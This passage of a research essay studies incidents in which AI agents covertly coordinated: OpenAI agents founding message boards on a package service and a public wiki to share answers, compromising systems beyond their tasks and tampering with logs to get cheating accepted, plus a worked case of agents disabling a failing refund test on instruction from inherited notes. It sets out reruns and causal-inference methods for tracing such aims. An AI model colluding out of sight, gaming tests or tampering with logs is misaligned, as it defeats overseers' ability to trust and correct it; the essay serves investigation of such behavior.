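The rebuild left the tasks and most of the harness unchanged, and both made the behavior more likely. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculated the 47-fold difference mentioned earlier from these percentages. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

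This is strong evidence that difficulty matters, even allowing for the extra time that agents spend on tasks they can't finish. The founders had also run into difficulty. The agent that wrote the first note in May was missing a file it needed, and PHASEONE10841 posted only after it had decided that its task was impossible. OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board, and it had given some agents far more than its products allow.

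However, an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, several times the number that used the board.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from its products. In this setup, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its level with the simpler research prompts. The drop is too large to ignore, but OpenAI doesn't report the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it changed the harness and the prompt together.

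The experiment also measured a different behavior from leaving messages. An agent can leave a message without compromising anything, as the agents did in May with credentials that OpenAI had given them. The hundredfold reduction therefore may not apply to founding or joining a board, and a rerun would have to count messages to find out.

The split between the two models is even less informative than it looks. The transcripts that matched the search for the board include 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. That looks like a ninefold difference in tendency, but METR doesn't report how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If nine times as many ran on the research model, the two would have joined at the same rate. The transcripts do establish that GPT-5.6 Sol can join a board, so joining was not peculiar to the research model. (Dividing the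 remaining behavior among model, task and harness would take the separate arms described in the last section.)

### The posts on a public wiki

Agents built a message board on a little-used German wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer timed series of questions. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and to find out which questions might come next.

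The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11, one day before the first note in the package service. They first posted successfully on the German wiki on May 24. Mass coordination began on June 16, and the activity largely stopped around June 22. OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was not connected to the Hugging Face incident, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* In early September, Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reported that OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own.

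Collusion.wiki also says that these agents were probably distinct from those that attacked Hugging Face. But two groups of agents can be distinct without being independent evidence about a model. If both were OpenAI's, they may have had related weights, similar training with the collaboration tool and similar harnesses, any of which could explain why both groups had a board.

The wiki runs may themselves have been training runs, in which case successful cheating there could also have shaped later models. The researchers don't know whether the questions belonged to training or to an evaluation. In OpenAI's illustration of the messages it found in training, one agent posts the answer to a question and asks for the answer to another, much as agents did on the wiki. But OpenAI calls the example hypothetical, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the wiki runs were part of training.

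Some similarities between the wiki and the package service can be explained without inheritance. Agents on the wiki gave some backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ", which made the pages last longer because an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On the package service, agents used "zz", which moved messages to the top of a list. Each habit was useful where it appeared, so neither group need have learned it from the other.

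The administrator's deletions were also an accidental removal experiment, but a much weaker one. At the peak, he removed about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400. New agents could still read the remaining pages, so the continued posting is almost no evidence of whether they would have started again from an empty wiki.

The questions in the wiki case were answerable, but the time limits were short and many agents received the same questions. So an impossible task isn't necessary for this kind of behavior. It may be enough that an agent needs something and has reason to think another agent has it. The researchers had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they could not separate founders from joiners as METR did.

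### Reruns that would separate the explanations

A useful rerun would start each instance with its own private copy of the package service and a simulated internet. The first set of copies would contain no trace of other agents, and the second would contain only other agents' package downloads. The third would add a single request for help, and the fourth would contain the whole message board as it stood on July 5. The first two sets would test whether agents start a board on their own, and the last two would test whether they join one that others have started. Private copies would also make the runs independent, which they weren't in July.

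The other explanations need comparisons in which the service starts empty but something else changes.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Something survived the rebuild | An exact copy of the service from July 7 against a newly made empty one | More founding in the copy |
| Training rewarded use of the board | The research model against a version retrained with private package services | Less founding in the retrained version |
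| The collaboration tool taught the habit | The research model against a version retrained without the tool | Less founding in the retrained version |
| Impossible tasks prompted it | Solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks | More founding with the unsolvable versions |
| The research harness permitted it | The same model with the production harness, then with the production prompt alone | Fewer messages with one or both changes |

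Comparing the model with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before May would cost much less than retraining. But the checkpoint would also lack everything else the model learned afterwards, so the comparison is a weaker test of what the board contributed.

Measuring how often agents join a board should take fairly few runs if joining is common, but measuring how often they found one may take many more. If one run in 10,000 founds a board, it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. At five million each, 30,000 runs would use 150 billion tokens, about six times as many as were in the 60,000 coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected. Using only unsolved tasks and large budgets should make founding more common and reduce the number of runs needed, though the result would then apply only to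 those conditions.

Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes a rerun that varied the board's contents or the model's training history. The closest published test is OpenAI's preliminary comparison of harnesses. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage and preserved the old service's data, so it may still be able to run most of these comparisons.

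## What a surviving or vanishing aim proves

People who order reruns usually want to know about a cause, such as why yesterday's agent left the refund test off or whether model A is safe to keep. The experiments produce rates, which can answer one of these questions and leave the other open. The table assumes the team has checked for leaks and kept the harness constant.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Next arm to run |
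|---|---|---|---|
| The aim vanishes without the notes (70% to 0 of 60 runs) | In this folder, the aim needs the notes | Whether A would adopt other aims from other files, and whether a longer run would bring this one back | Notes with a different aim, then a longer run |
| It weakens (70% to 20%) | The notes raise the rate, and something else can produce the aim too | Whether the remaining 20% comes from the model, the task or a second file | The clean folder with a test that can pass, then with model B |
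| It survives (70% to 68%) | Deleting the notes will not repair the problem | Whether the notes drove the original runs, and whether another file backs them up | Notes that specify an unusual way to disable the test |
| It returns late in a long run | The model and task can produce the aim without inherited files | Whether notes written during the run helped | Chains of sessions, deleting new notes after each |
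| It follows the history in a swap | The history is enough to change the recipient | Whether the source needed it, and whether an aim or only a habit passed on | The source without its notes |
| It stays with the model in a swap | The model acts alike with either history | Whether the notes stated the aim clearly, and whether other models do the same | Questions about the notes' content, then a third model |

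The most serious misreadings are to conclude that the notes had no effect because the aim survived, or that nothing is wrong with the model because the aim vanished.

### Notes can cause an aim that would have appeared anyway

Suppose the rate is 70% with the notes and 68% without them. In one of the original runs, the agent opened the notes in its second tool call, wrote that it would leave the refund test off as instructed, and never looked at the test. Without the notes, the agent would have enabled the test, failed to fix the rounding, and disabled the test again. The notes caused the agent's behavior in that run, even though the test would have ended up disabled without them.

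Philosophers call this preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire. A's shot caused the dictator's death, even though B would have killed him if A had not fired.

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) handled such cases by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A taking aim. No such chain starts from B. In the refund run, the chain would go from the note to the agent's decision to the disabled test.

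The last link is weaker for the agent than for the assassins. B had given up his shot, but an agent that read the note and failed to follow it might still have run into the failing test an hour later. Lewis later changed his theory because of doubts about preemption. In the later version, as Goh (2020) explains, causation depends on whether changing the details of one event would change the details of another, directly or through a chain of such influences.

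To test for that kind of influence, the payment team can start every run with the refund test enabled, then give half the agents a note telling them to disable it with a skip marker and the other half a note telling them to comment it out. If nearly all agents in the clean folder use a skip marker, but most of those told to comment the test out do so, the note affected their behavior even if the overall rate of disabling the test didn't change. An agent could still have decided on its own to disable the test and taken only the method from the note.

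*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives a more formal criterion, under which we may hold some facts fixed before removing a suspected cause. In Halpern's later version, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses, those facts must stay as they were in the actual case. In the refund run, the agent never reached its own decision to disable the test. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the note, nothing keeps the test off, so the note counts as a cause. If we remove the agent's own tendency to disable failing tests, the agent still follows the note. The test then stays off whichever facts we hold fixed, so that tendency was not a cause.

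The test works only if the investigator can tell which route the agent took. In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A description that includes only the two throws and the broken bottle isn't enough to determine whose throw broke it, so it has to include whose rock hit. Halpern and Pearl compare this to evidence in court, where the side a bullet entered the body from can show who fired it.

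For an agent, this evidence has to come from the log. If the agent disabled the test at call 40 and first opened the notes at call 60, the notes can't have caused that action. If the harness loaded the notes at launch, the order of events can't rule them out, and the team has to rely on the agent's reasoning or on an unusual detail it copied from them.

Sometimes an agent cites both the note and the failing test as reasons, and either would have been enough on its own. Halpern and Pearl count both as causes. Lewis declined to judge such cases because, he wrote, "I lack firm naive opinions about them". The team doesn't need to settle this question, since neither repair will work without the other.

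The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Northcott's argument that causation can still be the same thing as making a difference, even in cases of preemption. Making a difference is what matters for choosing a repair, but an incident report that explains what happened in a particular run also needs the log.

### How many runs needed the notes

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. In the refund test, among runs that had the notes and showed the aim, it is the share that would not have shown the aim without the notes. Reruns can only bound this share.

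If the team could watch each of 100 runs both with and without the notes, then at A's rates of 70% and 20%, 70 runs would show the aim with the notes and 20 would show it without them. If those 20 are all among the 70, the other 50 needed the notes, which is 71% of the 70. If the 20 are all among the 30 runs that don't show the aim with the notes, then all 70 needed the notes, and the notes prevented the aim in the 20. So between 71% and 100% of the runs that showed the aim with the notes needed them.

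With p₁ as the rate with the notes and p₀ as the rate without them, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

| Rate with the notes | Rate without them | Share of runs with the aim that needed the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (model A) | 20% | 71% to 100% |
| 40% (model B) | 2% | 95% to 100% |
| 70% (the aim survives) | 68% | 3% to 46% |

Even when the aim survives almost unchanged, the notes could have been necessary for it in nearly half of the original runs, provided that they prevented it in about as many other runs. The bounds also don't detect preemption, where the agent followed the notes but would have disabled the test anyway. Such a run counts as one where the notes weren't necessary. Halpern and Pearl therefore distinguish necessity from actual causation.

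Courts have often accepted a doubled risk as showing that a cause was more probably than not responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious if nothing confounds the comparison, because the share of cases due to the cause must then be above half. The notes multiply A's rate by 3.5, well above the required doubling.

The calculation treats 70% and 20% as the true rates. With 100 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the lower bound of 71% is about 57% to 81%. With 20 runs per arm, it is about 28% to 89%, which is too wide to conclude much.

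If the notes never prevent the aim, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the share is exactly 71%. That assumption could easily be false here, since a note about the refund test draws attention to the test, and a careful instance might then repair it instead of overlooking it. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) also warns that monotonicity may not hold in practice. The team should therefore report the range.

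The bounds also require that the runs with and without the notes be alike in every other way. Random assignment meets this requirement in the experiment, but the result applies to yesterday's run only if that run started under the same conditions. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 patients not given it. From these figures, the usual formula gives only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused the patient's death.

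Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Those 28 deaths among all 2,000 patients are a rate of 14 per 1,000, which is the death rate the trial found without the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore among those who avoided it. The patient in the lawsuit chose the drug and would have lived without it, so the drug was certainly responsible for the death.

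Agents similarly select themselves when they choose whether to open a topic file. Suppose 60 of 100 agents open the notes, and 55 of those leave the test off, as do 15 of the 40 that never open them. If an unopened file has no effect, those 15 would have left the test off anyway. So only 5 of the 20 agents that would leave it off without the notes are among those that opened them. At least 50 of the 55, or 91%, therefore needed the notes to leave the test off, and the range for the share that needed them among all 70 runs with the test off narrows to between 71% and 79%.

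*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) systematically narrows the bounds using partial knowledge of how causes work. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows them using other measured characteristics. Suppose half the runs come from projects with a release deadline, where the rates are 95% and 38%, and half from projects without one, where they are 45% and 2%. The overall rates are still 70% and 20%, but calculating the bounds separately for each group and combining them gives a range of 71% to 76%.

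### What "the same run without the notes" means

The probability of necessity assumes that a given run would have had a definite outcome without the notes. For a patient taking a drug, this kind of assumption is reasonable, because genes and general health stay much the same with or without the drug. Tian and Pearl warn that the assumption becomes doubtful when a process is inherently random. A language model's output is partly random at every token, because the software samples each token from the model's probabilities.

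One answer is to keep the random numbers and change only the notes. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer random numbers that could have produced an observed text and reuse them after changing the model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which token A has a 60% probability, token B has 40%, and the software draws A. If a change raises A's probability to 70%, the method always produces A again.

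Whether an individual run needed the notes to produce the aim depends on the sampling procedure, and another procedure with the same probabilities can give a different answer. Suppose a single random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides whether an agent leaves the refund test off. One sampler leaves it off when the number is below 0.7 with the notes and below 0.2 without them, so 71% of the runs that leave it off with the notes would not have done so without them. Another leaves it off when the number is above 0.3 with the notes and below 0.2 without them, so none of the runs that leave it off with the notes would have done so without them. Both samplers leave the test off 70% of the time with the notes and 20% without them, so no number of reruns could tell them apart.

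Matching random numbers token by token also makes little sense once two runs have diverged. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the agent meets a lion instead, option 2 is to confront it. A method that favors the same token therefore predicts that the agent will confront the lion because it cautiously hid from the bear.

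Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of the action, such as "cautious", and look for actions with that meaning in the new situation. The marker in the refund case already does something similar, since it covers every way of leaving the test off. Their method can give a more sensible account of what a run might have done. But they also prove that its predictions, averaged over the randomness, match the ordinary rates in the changed situation, so the method can't replace running the clean arm.

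The team can avoid most of this difficulty by making a claim about chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis held that in random processes, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. If someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and it explodes, they are a cause of the explosion even though the bomb might have exploded at the lower setting. So the team can report that the notes raised the chance of the aim from 20% to 70% for an instance starting in this folder, without claiming to know what any particular run would have done without them.

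### Adopting an aim is also a disposition

Suppose A never leaves the refund test off in 60 runs without the notes. Then the notes were clearly needed for this behavior in this folder. But a note affects a run only if the model acts on it, and models differ in how readily they do so.

The clearest example so far is DeepSeek R1, which hid tampering with a math test, apparently to stay consistent with a supposed earlier instance of itself. Singh and colleagues did not find this motive in the other models they studied. Deleting the note would have removed R1's reason for that deception but left it just as ready to follow the next such note. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 resisted the drifted portfolio.

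Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency can measure this readiness. It is the chance that a run that had no notes and did not show the aim would have shown it with the notes. If the notes raise the rate, this probability lies between (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀), which gives 63% to 88% for A and 39% to 41% for B. B's runs needed the notes more often than A's did, but B is much less likely to take up the aim when it finds them.

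Developers want agents to follow project files, so a high value is not a fault in itself. To find out whether A too readily adopts a harmful aim, the team has to vary what the notes ask for. Suppose both models follow a harmless note about naming test files in 90% of runs. A follows "Keep the refund test disabled" in 70% of runs and B in 40%, but A follows "Run the full suite twice before every commit" in 30% and B in 85%. A's problem would then seem to be a tendency to follow notes that save it work, which teaching it to ignore files in general would not fix.

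Singh and colleagues also distinguish factors that give a model a reason to act from factors that only make it feel free to act on a reason it already has. The note about the refund test could do either. To find out which, the team can give A a note that grants general permission without mentioning refunds, such as "Use your judgment about unreliable tests." If the rate rises almost as much as with the original note, A probably had the motive already, and the aim's disappearance would have been weak evidence of safety.

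An aim can also vanish because the agent suspects a test. In the funding-email experiment, Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost the same whether or not it wrote that the scenario might be a test. It wrote this in fewer than 10% of runs, and they excluded those runs from their main analysis. This suggests that suspicion had little effect in that experiment, though a model can suspect a test without writing so.

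### Evidence from training and from inside the model

File ablations can show that a model has a tendency, but not where it came from. To investigate that, a developer with saved checkpoints can run several of them on the same snapshot, with and without the notes. The rates below are invented.

| Version of model A | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 10% |
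| Halfway through | 2% | 60% |
| Finished model | 20% | 70% |

The first half of reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to act on the notes but barely changed what it did without them. The second half raised the rate at which it disabled the test without them from 2% to 20%. A developer who looked only at the right-hand column would miss this increase almost entirely. Detecting it would take about 47 runs for each version.

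One weakness of comparing checkpoints is that training also changes skills. An early checkpoint may leave the test alone because it can't run the test suite, so the team has to confirm, as with model B, that it reaches the failing test. The finished model may also find the notes easier to follow because it wrote them. Using notes from a different model could help check this. The comparison also shows when the rate changed, but not which part of the training data changed it.

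Inspecting the training data can suggest an answer. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to use a language model to count similar incidents in the data. In the refund case, they could look for runs in which an agent disabled a test and still received a high score. Finding many would make training a plausible cause, but it wouldn't show that those runs had any effect. Training could still be the cause even if they found none, since Kaplan's small Qwen model became more self-interested after training on harmful medical advice. Retraining the model without the suspect runs would test their effect directly, but it is by far the most expensive option.

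The agent's written reasoning is easy to collect and is often the only sign of which route led to the aim, but it is incomplete. Filtering sentences about the note's author out of R1's reasoning reduced its deception much less than changing the author did. Agents may also interfere with the record. In the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research found that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to get the scorer to accept cheating. The payment team should save its logs somewhere the agents can't write. Outside investigators have less control over the evidence. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact the report the team published.

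Measurements of the model's internal activity could help when the written reasoning doesn't mention the aim. An investigator could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect when an agent is about to disable a test. If the signal appeared before the agent opened the notes, the notes probably didn't start the aim. But the probe might respond to any mention of disabled tests, including the one in the notes, rather than to an intention. The investigator should therefore also try it on notes that discuss the test without suggesting that anyone disable it.

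Changing the internal activity and rerunning the agent gives stronger evidence than reading it, but it requires access to the weights and may disturb other abilities. Published results don't yet justify much confidence in internal measurements, which gave no advantage in the test by Karvonen and colleagues.

Since nobody can look up the true motive, Singh and colleagues recommend combining methods whose errors are unrelated. An agent's reasoning and its answers in a later interview don't meet that condition very well, because the same model wrote both. A file ablation and a checkpoint comparison are a better pair. A leftover copy of the notes could spoil the ablation, and an unskilled early checkpoint could spoil the comparison, but those faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong conclusion.

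### The objection that files and model can't be separated

Someone could accept all these measurements and still object that the division between files and model is false, and that the question of which one the aim came from therefore has no answer. An agent's behavior always depends on both its weights and the text it reads. A note has no effect unless the weights make the model respond to it, and even in an empty workspace the agent responds to a prompt. What earlier agents wrote may also have shaped the weights, as may have happened with OpenAI's message board.

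This is correct about dividing credit, and the earlier tables showed that the model has no unique share. But the payment team can delete the notes without changing the model, or replace the model without changing the notes. It can measure the effect of each repair, whether or not anyone regards the files and the model as separate causes.

Halpern and Pearl accept a similar limit on their definition of actual cause. Whether something counts as a cause depends on the chosen variables and equations, and two closely related choices can give opposite answers. They see this as an advantage because it directs the argument to which description of the situation is better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) addresses the worry that this dependence makes causal judgments subjective, and asks what makes a model appropriate. For the payment team, the available repairs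 are a good guide to choosing a model, since one that combined the notes and the weights into a single variable could not represent deleting one and keeping the other.

The objection has more force over longer periods, because a new model will also write new notes. B leaves the refund test off in 40% of runs with A's notes in the folder, but in the earlier swap it did so in only 10% with its own notes. If B's notes eventually replaced A's, changing only the model would lower A's original 70% rate by 30 points at first and by 60 later. The team should therefore state when it measured a repair's effect, and measure it again after the new model has worked in the folder for a while.
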